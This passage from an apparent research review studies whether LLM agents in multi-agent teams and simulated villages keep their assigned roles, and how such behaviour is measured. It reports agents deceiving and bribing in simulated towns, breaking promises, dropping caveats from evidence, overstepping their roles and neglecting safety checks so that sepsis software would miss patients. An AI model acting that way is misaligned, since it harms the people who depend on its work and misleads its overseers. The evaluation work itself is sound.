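| Weigh | Decision follows a vague majority | 20–71% | 48% | 28% |
| Verify | Ruling repeats a planted error | 0–7% | 3% | 3% |
| Relay | Report drops both of a claim's limits | 20–65% | 47% | 33% |

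The agents went wrong after they had read the files. They had tools to list, search and read files, and in the median episode they opened every file in the case. At the conference, 6,615 of 6,632 outputs contained a decision in the required form.

For the court cases, Xie and colleagues misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the record correct. The error reached 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. Human readers checked a sample of 15 rulings labeled as containing the error and confirmed only five, so the true rate may be lower. The low rate may overstate how well the judge verifies claims, because the task told it to begin by stating what the lower court had held, which was usually the misstated fact. Supreme Court cases are also famous enough that a model may remember them.

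Most judges avoided counsel's error without mentioning it. When given only a title and a task, they named the mistake and rejected it in 9% of rulings. Silence may be good enough for someone who reads the ruling, but a court that has to deal with the same counsel next week needs the mistake named.

In the parliamentary inquiries, two witnesses on opposite sides each made a factual claim with two limits, such as a small sample or a short time period. Claude Opus 5 dropped both limits from 20% of the claims it cited, and GLM-5.3-Flash dropped both from 65%. In those cases, the model presented a provisional finding as plain fact, and anyone working from its report could not tell that the limits were missing.

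These percentages depend heavily on who reads the reports. When three people labelled a sample of the same reports, one found both limits missing from 14% of cited claims and another from 85%. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single percentage, as long as the same reader's standard applies to every model.

### One paper and two sets of reviews

One example is a paper that ICLR accepted. The set-up is the benchmark's, but the details of the reviews are invented. In the control version, three of the paper's four reviews are detailed and favour acceptance. One of these reviewers points out that the improvement in the second experiment vanishes when the new component is removed, so the component must be causing the improvement. The fourth review is vague and negative. Its reviewer writes that the novelty is limited and the experiments could be more extensive.

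An agent acting as area chair reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' rebuttal, then recommends acceptance. A second agent, acting as programme chair, reads the recommendation and the same documents, then accepts the paper.

The adversarial version keeps the same paper and the authors' defence, but three vague reviews score the paper 3, 3 and 2, and the only detailed review argues for acceptance. An area chair that weighed the arguments would check the vague complaints against the paper, while one that just counted the scores would recommend rejection and could easily justify it with a paragraph about limited novelty.

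Given only a title and a task, the eight models rejected papers the conference had accepted half the time when three vague reviews criticized them. They accepted papers the conference had rejected 46% of the time when three vague reviews praised them. Between the control and adversarial versions, 441 decisions switched from matching the conference's decision to matching the vague majority, and none switched the other way.

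### When a majority deserves to win

A chair that follows three reviewers against one isn't necessarily neglecting its duty. Suppose that each reviewer is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that a paper is equally likely to deserve acceptance or rejection. The odds in favour of the majority in a 3:1 split are then

(0.6 / 0.4)³ × (0.4 / 0.6) = (0.6 / 0.4)² = 2.25,

so the majority is right about 69% of the time. Among 119 real ICLR papers with a 3:1 split, the majority matched the conference's decision 78% of the time, although the reviewers had of course influenced that decision.

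It is also unclear whether the detailed dissenter was right. In a small pilot, two machine-learning specialists checked the reviews of four papers. When they checked individual claims, they found the dissenter's accurate more often than a vague reviewer's. But when asked which side was better grounded overall, one specialist chose the majority on all four papers and the other chose it on three.

Xie and colleagues ran several controls that answer part of this objection. In the most useful one, the agents saw the paper without any reviews, and their decisions differed from the conference's 31% of the time. An agent that ignored the reviews would therefore still have appeared to follow the adversarial majority in 31% of cases, so only the other 17 points of the 48% reflect the effect of the reviews. For Claude Opus 5 that effect was zero, so its 20% is not evidence of neglect. For GLM-5.3 it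 was 47 points, which means that on almost half of the papers, net, three vague reviews changed the decision the model would have reached from the paper alone.

Another control removed every numerical score, and majority following fell by only three points, so the models were responding to which side the reviews took rather than to the scores. When two detailed reviews faced two vague ones, the models leaned towards the detailed side, even when it argued against the conference's decision, so they can evidently tell a better argument from a worse one. But in a test with four models and 30 papers, they followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it was 2:1, 53% at 3:1 and 62% at 4:1.

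This rise doesn't prove neglect by itself, because an agent that reasoned well about evidence would also give more weight to a larger majority. The experiment with real votes is stronger evidence. Xie and colleagues kept the reviewers' actual 3:1 split and changed only which side had the detailed arguments. In 691 of 711 pairs, the chair's two decisions were the same. The submitted paper itself may have settled many of these, but a chair whose job is to weigh arguments should surely have responded to the swap more often.

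The case for following a majority is also weaker in an agent team than at a conference, because the formula assumes independent mistakes. Three subordinates running on the same model, like the village's substitutes, may well make the same mistakes.

### What a list of duties changes

When the prompt included the duties, the excess over the paper-only rate disappeared for the eight models as a group, though nine points of it remained for GLM-5.3. Judges also confronted counsel more often, naming and rejecting the planted error in 25% of rulings instead of 9%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's did not change.

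Committee chairs preserved more of the witnesses' limits, but they also cited different claims, and that alone could explain the improvement. A fairer comparison uses only the 723 claims that a model cited under both prompts. The chairs kept limits that had been lost under the other prompt for 139 of these claims, and dropped limits that had been kept for 51. This is a real gain, but the agents were still far from preserving limits reliably. Under one of the three human readers' standards, the gains in both the court and the inquiries disappeared.

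The benefit also depended on the harness, the software around the model. On a set of harder cases, the list of duties raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's combined score by 26 points in DeepSeek's own harness and by two points in the harness used for the main study. Developers can't assume that a role specification tested in one harness will work as well in another.

The programme chair was meant to be a safeguard but made almost no difference. When its prompt gave only a title and a task, it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. If it had decided from the paper alone, it would have disagreed in at least 160 of them, because paper-only decisions sided with the vague majority that much less often. When the prompt also listed its duties, which included overruling an area chair that had merely tallied votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939 cases. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted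 for 28 of the 48 disagreements. The drop in majority following must therefore have come almost entirely from the area chairs, which had also received a list of duties.

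## How role-keeping is measured

The four views differ partly because they rely on different measures. Altera inferred villagers' jobs from the goals the villagers wrote down. The shopkeeping benchmarks record money and the day sales stopped. Akkil and colleagues counted crimes. The studies of work teams used LLM judges or changed what an agent had to read.

The invented miller delivers flour every day but has stopped checking the grain for mould. Its goals are still about milling, so Altera's method would label it a steady miller. It makes money and commits no crimes, and a judge looking for overstepping would find none. Only a measure of whether it checks the grain would reveal the problem. The same agent could therefore be evidence that agents keep their jobs or that they neglect them, depending on what the researchers chose to record.

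### Stated goals and counted actions

Stated goals are easy to collect, but agents often don't do what they announce. Akkil and colleagues measured the gap between words and actions for corrupt offers by checking them against town records. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote deals went through, one of which ended with the recipient returning the money, and no bribe succeeded. The gap is probably smaller for farming, since a corrupt deal needs a second agent to agree and a farmer can start digging alone. Still, a village could look fully staffed when judged by its agents' stated goals while much of the work remained undone.

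Action counts avoid this problem but need a denominator, such as days or total actions. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but the Grok town had far fewer crimes in total because it lasted only about four days instead of 15. Crimes made up 5.3% of actions in the Gemini town and 4.6% in the Grok town.

Counting only one kind of action can also mislead. When Kim and colleagues enforced permissions, verifiers tried to edit code far less often, but executors did some of their own planning 416 times, up from 261. The combined count fell only from 517 to 488, so the permissions may have shifted overstepping from verifiers to executors more than they reduced it. However, an executor that receives only a short brief has to fill in some of the plan, so it may be harsh to call that overstepping.

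### The role clarity score

A different approach is to compare what an agent writes with its role description. Zhou and colleagues do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings point in similar directions. For agent i and role j, they calculate the cosine similarity s_ij between the agent's messages and the role's description. They then convert each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

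p_ij = e^(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_ik/τ),

where τ controls how much small differences count. If each agent's text matched its own role and no other, the table of shares P would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is the identity matrix I. The role clarity score measures how close P comes to this:

C = 1 / (1 + ‖P − I‖),

where ‖P − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

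Suppose that a chief executive and a product officer each write messages with a share of 0.9 for their own role and 0.1 for the other's. All four entries of P − I are then 0.1 or −0.1, so the norm is √0.04 = 0.2 and the score is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. If both agents' messages resemble both roles equally, the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5, so with two agents a score of 0.5 means that a reader can't tell from the text who has which job.

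Zhou and colleagues trained the chief executive and product officer in ChatDev, once with a term that rewards role clarity and once without it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Tasks with overstepping | Role clarity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| Examples of agents keeping to their roles | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| The same examples, plus the role clarity term | 8.4% | 0.91 |

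The score evidently doesn't track the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Ordinary training removed more than three quarters of the overstepping but left the score unchanged. Adding the role clarity term raised the score greatly but reduced overstepping by only another two points. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training eliminated overstepping, yet the score was still only 0.53.

One likely reason is that the model being trained also produces the embeddings of its own messages, while the embeddings of the role descriptions stay fixed. Training can therefore raise the score by changing how the model represents a message, even if the message itself hardly changes.

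Yang and colleagues also report a "role clarity score", but theirs is the cosine similarity between an agent's text and its own role description, with no comparison to other roles. This score can be higher for a method that leaves more overstepping. In MetaGPT with Llama, overstepping remained in 15.3% of tasks with one remedy, which scored 0.813, and in 19.3% with another, which scored 0.834. The two papers' role clarity scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

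### Role-drift energy

Maliha and colleagues combine text similarity with explicit rules in a score they call role-drift energy. They calculate it for each message:

E = α·D_out + β·D_leak + γ·D_speech + δ·D_contract.

One of their examples is an executor, an agent that carries out approved steps, which writes that it will update the shared memory to mark a request as approved. Each term picks up a different problem with this message:

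- *Out-of-role deviation* (D_out): Software converts the message into a vector of length 1. Each role has a set of directions built from its description and from examples of good conduct. This term is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside the executor's directions.
- *Leakage* (D_leak): This is the squared length of the part that lies within the other roles' directions. Updating memory is the memory-writer's job, so the message should score highly here.
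- *Speech acts* (D_speech): A classifier estimates how confident it is that the message asserts, verifies, delegates and so on. The term adds up its confidence in the acts that the role does not permit.
- *Contract breaches* (D_contract): This is the number of rules in the role's contract that the message broke.

In a pilot, Maliha and colleagues used a rubric to label turns as stable or drifted, then averaged each term:

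| Term | Weight | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-role deviation | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract breaches | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Energy | | 0.36 | 1.47 |

For drifted turns, the sum is 0.57 + 0.49 + (0.5 × 0.36) + (0.75 × 0.31) ≈ 1.47. The fourfold gap indicates that the score agrees with the rubric on average, but averages don't show how often the two disagree on individual turns.

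About 72% of the energy in drifted turns comes from the first two terms, which depend on the direction of the message's vector, and much less comes from breaches of the written rules. Drifted turns averaged 0.31 contract breaches. Since breaches are counted in whole numbers, at least 69% of these turns broke no rule that the software could detect.

This reliance on geometry can make scores misleading when roles overlap. A verifier and a retriever, for example, should both cite evidence. If a verifier's message lies entirely within directions that the two roles share, it has an out-of-role deviation of 0 but a leakage of 1, so its energy is at least 1. A message unrelated to any role has a deviation of 1 and no leakage, so its energy is also at least 1. Ideal verification and irrelevant chatter could therefore receive the same score. Real messages fall between these extremes, but the risk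 grows with team size because each role can contribute up to 16 directions. In a team of 12, the other 11 agents can contribute up to 176.

Maliha and colleagues recognise that roles legitimately overlap. They audited 100 turns with such overlap and found that ATC's correction step, which rewrites messages that stray from the role, did harm in about 6% of cases. This suggests that the rewriting seldom does harm in these turns, but it doesn't show that the score was low for legitimate shared work.

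The main results are also partly circular, because ATC uses the parts of the energy score to decide how to rewrite a message, and the paper then presents lower energy as evidence that ATC works. In the largest teams, energy was 0.11 with ATC and 0.29 with the best rival method. The rise in task success from 66.8% to 76.4% is more convincing, because the energy score isn't used to grade the tasks. Those tasks came from EntCollabBench, a simulated company that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*.

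The comparison includes a single agent that did all the work alone. An automated judge rated its role consistency at 68.1%, and its energy was 0.39. A ten-agent team with ordinary role prompts had a rating of 72.6% and an energy of 0.34. It isn't clear what role the single agent was supposed to be consistent with. There were no other agents whose work it could take over, so its leakage should be zero by the paper's definition.

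The ordinary team's energy of 0.34 is odd too, because it is lower than the pilot's average of 0.36 for stable turns. If 72.6% of the team's turns had the stable average and the rest had the drifted average of 1.47, its energy would be (0.726 × 0.36) + (0.274 × 1.47) ≈ 0.66, almost twice the reported figure. Maliha and colleagues reasonably warn that the pilot averages are not limits for the benchmark results, so nobody can treat 0.36 as the normal level and 1.47 as a sign of trouble in another system.

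The most serious limitation for a study of abandonment is that the benchmark figure averages over the turns agents take. An agent that stops posting takes no turns and drops out of the average, so the team's energy could improve when its worst member leaves.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

The most favourable evidence for LLM judges comes from Yang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o judge agreed at least 96% of the time with human labels that they had assigned themselves. Their question was also unusually well suited to an LLM judge. The prompt listed every role's duties and told GPT-4o to ignore the quality of the work, so it only had to decide from the message whether, say, a reviewer had written the program.

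A judge does much worse when the answer lies elsewhere. To find deception in Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked its flags against the town's records of credits, votes and actions:

| Town | Confirmed | False | Impossible to check | All flags for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
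| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The records confirmed 43% of the flags in the mixed town and 31% in the Gemini town. Among flags on claims that could be checked, they confirmed about 63% in both towns. The judge did better in the Claude town, where none of its 29 flags was false, although 11 of them concerned experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims and measure the response.

Some of the judge's errors would be particularly damaging in a study of roles. An agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The judge flagged the complaint as a fabrication, although the records showed that both accusations were true. The same kind of error could lower a guard's score for correctly reporting a theft, which is part of its job. The judge received at most 300 characters of an action's details and nothing from outside the batch, so it often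 could not check what had happened.

Akkil and colleagues checked only what the judge had flagged, so their audit doesn't show how many lies the judge missed. Raw counts also overstate the number of incidents. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes, because a claim sent to five neighbours counted as five flags.

Xie and colleagues found intermediate agreement between their judge and human readers on RI-Bench. They compared the judge's labels with the majority verdict of three readers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.63 for court rulings and 0.68 for parliamentary reports. The judge did worst on the rarest failure, the planted error, where the readers rejected most of the labels they checked.

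The readers also disagreed, and one labelled 76 of 100 rulings as having corrected the error. If people can't agree on what counts as a correction, replacing the judge won't fix the measure. Xie and colleagues therefore tried narrower questions, such as whether the ruling names counsel's statement as wrong. In a pilot, two new readers still agreed on only six of ten rulings. After a third reader settled the differences, the judge matched the result on eight of the ten.

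Simple text rules are an unreliable alternative. In RI-Bench, matching fixed patterns would have counted 396 rulings as repeating the planted error, while the judge counted 111. The difference is largely due to rulings that quote the error in order to reject it. Zhou and colleagues used ChatDev's closing marker to measure overstepping, and the rate for untrained Qwen was 46.4% or 67.0%, depending on how the marker had to be formatted.

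On this evidence, an LLM judge is fairly dependable at detecting overstepping that is visible in a message. To judge neglect or honesty, it also needs records. For example, a judge deciding whether the miller delivered its flour should see the bakery's stock list as well as the miller's account.

### Planting a mouldy sack

RI-Bench partly gets around this difficulty by changing an agent's inputs. In the village, researchers could slip a mouldy sack into the miller's grain. If the flour arrives as usual, the miller didn't check the grain. Ordinary deliveries would never reveal this, because clean grain makes good flour whether or not anyone has inspected it.

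To use this method, researchers need to know what a diligent agent would do, which is easy to define for checking for mould but hard for judging a scientific paper. The method also tests only one duty at one moment, so researchers would have to plant sacks throughout the season to find out whether the miller becomes careless over time.

Combining several such tests into one score loses information that a team choosing between models would need. Xie and colleagues score an agent by averaging how often it avoided each of three failures. Given only a job title and a task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.72 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.71. But DeepSeek's model was better at weighing arguments (0.62 against 0.49), and Sol was better at passing on witnesses' caveats (0.66 against 0.52).

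### Two guards

Even a completely accurate record of whether an agent is at its post can omit what matters to the agents that rely on it. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each guard a granary for 30 days, or 720 hours. Ana steps away for the last three minutes of every hour. Ben stays at his post for 11 days, leaves for 36 hours to help with a festival, then returns for the rest of the month. Each is absent for a total of 36 hours, or 5% of the time.

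Thieves arrive at random, once every ten days on average, and need half an hour to break the lock. Ana always gets back in time to stop them. Ben is away for 36 hours, so the expected number of arrivals during his absence is 36/240 = 0.15, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on duty | 95% | 95% |
| Time to first absence | 57 minutes | 11 days |
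| Length of each absence | 3 minutes | 36 hours |
| Chance of a theft | 0% | 14% |

The guards have the same share of time on duty, and Ben does far better on time to first absence, yet all the harm comes from Ben. If the thieves were watching the granary for a chance to steal, they would almost certainly succeed during his 36 hours away.

The result depends on how long the granary can safely go unguarded. If thieves needed only one minute, Ana's absences would be dangerous too. Thieves could succeed by arriving in the first two minutes of any of her absences. Those minutes add up to 24 hours over the month, so the expected number of thefts would be 0.10 for Ana, compared with 0.15 for Ben.

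### What a fuller record needs

The share of time on duty is a / (a + b), where a is the total time at work and b is the total time away. For Ana this is 57 / (57 + 3), counting the minutes in each hour, and for Ben it is 684 / (684 + 36), counting the hours in the month. The share depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it can't distinguish many brief absences from one long one. A useful record would contain at least five things:

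- *Time to first abandonment.* Researchers need to set a minimum length, or Ana's three minutes will count. They should also report how many agents were still working when the run ended, because a short run may finish before anyone has had time to leave.
- *Share of time on duty.* This shows how much work others could expect overall, though not when.
- *Rate of return.* This covers how many absent agents came back and how long they took. Without it, a guard that takes a day off and one that never returns may look the same for most of a run.
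- *Notice given.* Had Ben told the village a day ahead, someone could have taken his place. His absence would have been just as long but might have done no harm.
- *Unmet need among dependents.* This is the part of what they needed that they did not get from anyone.

The last of these can be written as

U = Σ max(0, need − received),

where the sum runs over days or some other period. Suppose that a baker needs ten sacks of flour a day and receives ten, four, none and ten over four days. Its unmet need is 6 + 10 = 16 sacks, or 40% of the total. If it had eight sacks in store, or a neighbour milled eight for it, that would fall to 20%. Only usable flour should count as received, since otherwise the miller that neglects the mould check would get full marks.

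Unmet need can't replace the other four measures. It may be zero because a neighbour did all the work of an absent miller, or high because the harvest failed while the miller waited at its post. Researchers need the agent's record to tell whether it left, as well as the dependents' record to tell whether its absence affected them.

### What existing benchmarks report

EntCollabBench comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring what dependents receive. It has 11 agents in six departments and 300 tasks, each requiring at least two departments. Agents often lack permission for a step, such as updating a personnel file, and must ask a colleague to do it. For operational tasks, Yu and colleagues compare each agent's tool calls with a reference and check the company's databases before and after the task, so an agent can't pass by merely reporting that it opened a ticket. For approvals, a program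 works out the correct decision from 290 policy rules.

This method is good at catching missing work, but the design allows little else to be recorded. The servers reject calls outside an agent's permissions, so attempts to overstep through the business systems can't succeed. Each task starts with new databases, and an agent works when it receives an instruction or a colleague's request. It has no post to leave between tasks, so there is no absence, return or notice to record.

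*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures task completion and the quality of collaboration with milestone-based indicators. Milestones show how far a group got, but a group can reach one after a member has left and another has covered for it. Neither benchmark came with labels for role drift, so Maliha and colleagues had to label the turns themselves.

TeamBench includes a rare measurement of how much information reaches the receiving agent. Kim and colleagues listed the critical terms in the requirements that the planner had to pass on to the executor. Over 792 runs, 79% of these terms appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The 24% figure understates how much got through, because an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, someone who checked only the planner's messages would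 have had reason to think the handover was going well.

TeamBench's results can also depend heavily on how researchers count an omitted duty. When *Global Coherence* reanalysed the published runs, teams passed 35.4% of the time and a single, fully informed agent passed 15.9%, mostly because single agents often omitted the final sign-off. When runs that lacked only a sign-off were counted as passes, the rates were 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither rule is obviously right. A missing sign-off is harmless if nobody would have read it but serious if another agent is waiting for it before releasing the software, and TeamBench has no such agent.

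The closest published figures for the five measures come from different benchmarks:

| Measure | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| Time to first abandonment | Average day on which sales stopped, in Vending-Bench |
| Share of time on duty | Share of the run before sales stopped, in Vending-Bench |
| Rate of return | None, only accounts of individual runs |
| Notice given | None |
| Unmet need among dependents | Share of days on which a machine stood empty, in AutoVend |

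The shopkeeping figures are indirect measures of role-keeping, since an agent may stop selling because it has run out of money, and the customers who depend on it are simulated. Researchers could probably calculate how often agents return to their jobs from existing logs, which usually record every action in order. Measuring whether agents give notice before leaving is harder, because it requires a setting in which an agent is free to leave and has somebody to tell.

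## What draws agents away, and whether being needed holds them

A full context window may explain why an agent forgets a duty, but not why it starts doing something else. In simulated societies, agents do this partly because of the drives developers build into them and what their neighbours do. Neighbours that need what an agent produces might also keep it in its job, but the evidence for this is thin. Most of it suggests that agents respond more to assigned duties, requests and signs of approval than to being needed.

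### A counter for boredom

Altera gave its Minecraft agents a simple form of boredom to keep them active. Robert Yang, the company's chief executive, describes it in Mitchell's interview *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025). Each agent has a number that rises steadily over time. When something happens, a language model judges whether it is interesting, and if so the number falls. If the number reaches a threshold set by Altera, the software sends the message "You feel bored" to the cognitive controller, the module that makes the agent's high-level decisions. The controller receives no information about the number until then.

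Yang doesn't give the settings, so these are invented. Suppose the number rises by one point a minute, an interesting event lowers it by five points (though never below zero), and the threshold is 20. A farmer weeding the same field has an interesting event every ten minutes. Its number climbs to 10 and drops to 5, climbs to 15 and drops to 10, then reaches the threshold at 30 minutes. A scout comes across a cave or a stranger every four minutes, so its number drops back to zero each time and never rises above 4.

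Away from zero, the average change per minute is

rise − (drop / minutes between interesting events),

which is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 for the farmer and 1 − 5/4 = −0.25 for the scout. With these settings, any job whose interesting events are more than five minutes apart will eventually bore the agent, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold to 40 only moves the farmer's first message from minute 30 to minute 70.

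Boredom seems likely to affect routine jobs most, and these are often the jobs a village needs every day. A farmer whose crops were failing would be less bored than one whose crops were thriving, and a guard at a quiet gate would be more bored than either. This is an inference from the mechanism, as Altera hasn't published a comparison of how long farmers keep their jobs with and without the boredom counter. A bored farmer also wouldn't have to leave, since it could try a new crop or talk to a neighbour. Developers could reduce the problem by having the model judge whether an event matters to a farmer, so that a ripening field would lower the counter.

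It isn't clear whether the counter was running in the specialisation experiment, where most villagers kept their roles for 20 minutes. Either way, these agents' drives were probably weak, because *Project Sid* lists the lack of robust drives such as survival and curiosity among its limitations. Agents in ordinary work teams usually have no such counter, so this kind of boredom can't explain why an agent reviewing code skips a check.

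Ambition can also pull an agent away. According to Altera's *What is Project Sid?*, agents advanced fastest in the game's technology when they talked less and pursued their own goals hard, but agents that did this too much failed at shared tasks that required them to change their goals. To fix this, Altera kept the agents' drives but made them attend to social influence as well. But Yang says in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* that when the public tried the agents, one would announce "I want to do my own thing" and run away. Refusing a player's request is not the same as leaving an assigned job, though the pull toward their own goals is similar.

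### A new goal every few seconds

Each time a farmer in Project Sid rewrote its social goal, boredom or a passing neighbour could lead it to stop farming. If it had an independent 1% chance of switching jobs at each rewrite, it would have a 30% chance of farming through a 20-minute run with 120 rewrites, and a 9% chance with 240. To have a 90% chance of lasting through 240 rewrites, it could switch at no more than about one rewrite in 2,300. The prompt's instruction to keep the same subgoal may have kept switches rare. An agent that reconsidered only once in 20 minutes would be more likely to keep its job, but it would also be slow to respond to an emergency such as a fire in the village.

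Many of the competing goals come from other agents. Yang told Mitchell about a day when Altera's chief technology officer logged in and found torches all over the ground. Some agents could not find certain villagers and had told the mayor, who decided to form a search party. The mayor's son had recently converted to Pastafarianism, a parody religion Altera had seeded in the town. He merged the search with a religious party and persuaded others to plant torches as beacons for the lost. Altera had told the mayor only to run the town and the priest only to spread the religion.

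Yang describes this as inventive cooperation, which it is, but he doesn't mention what the agents who planted the torches had been doing beforehand. If some of them were farmers, a neighbour's reasonable request drew them away from their fields, and a measure of cooperation would have counted this as a success.

### Promises that the agent doesn't keep

An agent can also fail the agents that depend on it without deciding to. Abby promised Bob a pickaxe and then went exploring because separate modules generated her speech and her actions. Yang says two such modules can produce conflicting outputs even when given the same information. The cognitive controller was meant to prevent this, but Altera deliberately left some conversation unconnected to action so that agents could chat about ideas and hopes.

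A false promise can do more harm than a refusal. If Abby had refused, Bob could have asked someone else or made his own pickaxe, but her promise gave him a reason to stop looking.

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested how a team copes with a member like this. They built a four-player version of the cooking game Overcooked with agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. Two agents bring ingredients to the cutting boards, a third moves the slices to the pots, and a fourth manages the pots and serves the soup. In 540 of the 720 episodes, a hidden prompt made one of the delivery agents misbehave about 30% of the time. It did so in one of three ways:

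- It promised one task in the chat and did another.
- It did useful work that belonged to its colleagues.
- It left half-prepared food on out-of-the-way tables.

The first two kinds of agent left the number of soups fairly close to normal, while the third reduced it much more. With every kind, teammates eventually named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes. When the culprit broke promises, 48% of the corrective messages involved the speaker changing its own plans to cover for it. Covering may have been easier because another agent already had the same delivery job. The culprit's behaviour was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a reminder would have brought it back to work.

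In half the episodes, Heo and colleagues told the other agents to identify who was causing each breakdown, as well as point out bottlenecks. The added instruction helped against the agent that misplaced food, but with it, teams that had no culprit made 37.5% fewer soups.

Broken promises also have sources other than separate modules. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) covers nine models that announced a move in a game before making it. In one game, the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. The rate of lying stayed between 35% and 41% in groups of three to ten and showed no trend, so agents did not consistently break their word more or less often when more colleagues could step in.

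### The farmer and the chef

The best-known story of an agent staying in its job because others needed it comes from Altera's simulations. BBC Science Focus reports that the villagers "persuaded a restless farmer to keep feeding the group" when it might have left to go on adventures. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* identifies the farmer as Olivia and describes her as giving up her personal ambitions for the good of the village.

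This is one anecdote, and each outlet gives it a single sentence. Neither reports how long Olivia stayed, what the villagers said to her or whether she stayed when Altera ran the simulation again. The main text of *Project Sid* doesn't include the story. There is also no count of farmers who left, and a company launching a product has little reason to publicise such cases.

Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show that Olivia kept farming because the villagers needed food, since they also asked her to stay. Yang told Mitchell that Altera prompted its agents to be pro-social, and developers generally train language models to go along with reasonable requests. A farmer that stays because someone asks might leave if a traveller asks more persuasively, and might not stay if the villagers are hungry but don't ask it to.

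A small experiment in *Project Sid* shows that an agent can also stay in its job but fail some of the agents that need it. Altera gave a chef the task of handing out a limited supply of food to four hungry characters, whose feelings about him differed. Over six repeats, he gave more to those he believed valued him.

The chef didn't break any rule, because his instructions apparently didn't specify how to divide the food. His feelings may not have caused the difference, since the characters could move and talk freely, and the friendlier ones may have asked more often or stayed closer. But all four were hungry, so hunger alone can't explain who ate.

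Total unmet need doesn't show how the shortfall is divided among dependents. Suppose the chef has eight meals and each of four characters needs four. If he gives everyone two, each is two short, and the total shortfall is eight. If he gives them four, three, one and none, the shortfalls are zero, one, three and four, which also add up to eight, but one character gets nothing. Researchers who record unmet need should therefore report it for each dependent separately.

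### When nobody is responsible for the whole

The strongest evidence against relying on need to keep agents in their jobs comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared teams of agents with single agents. Each team or single agent had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

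The two goals conflict. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The software that the agents built therefore showed which goal they had put first.

In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model as the single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

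Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a group fail to prevent a harm that they would prevent alone. Another model checked the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than agents working alone. Some agents that noticed the harm explained it away or treated it as someone else's responsibility.

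The researchers tried several ways to help the teams. Two of them worked best together. One made a single coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The other had the manager write a document setting out the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that advantage remained after allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing:

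| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team (points) | Advantage that remained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's advantage disappears once we account for those three behaviours, as we'd expect if the lead worked by making someone check. The document seems instead to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

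Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close it either. Giving that responsibility to one coder worked much better than giving it to all eight.

The statistical evidence for diffusion of responsibility has weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts was given the number of sepsis cases the software had missed, which could have biased it towards finding neglect in the worst runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The three behaviours were not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused both the lack of testing and the poor software. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the behaviours consistently explained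 part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points.

The result about the safety lead is firmer, because it comes from changing the prompts and measuring the software. It also held up fairly well in a third setting, where teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead wrote proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. But all the models were Anthropic's. The safety lead also had both more authority and more responsibility, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

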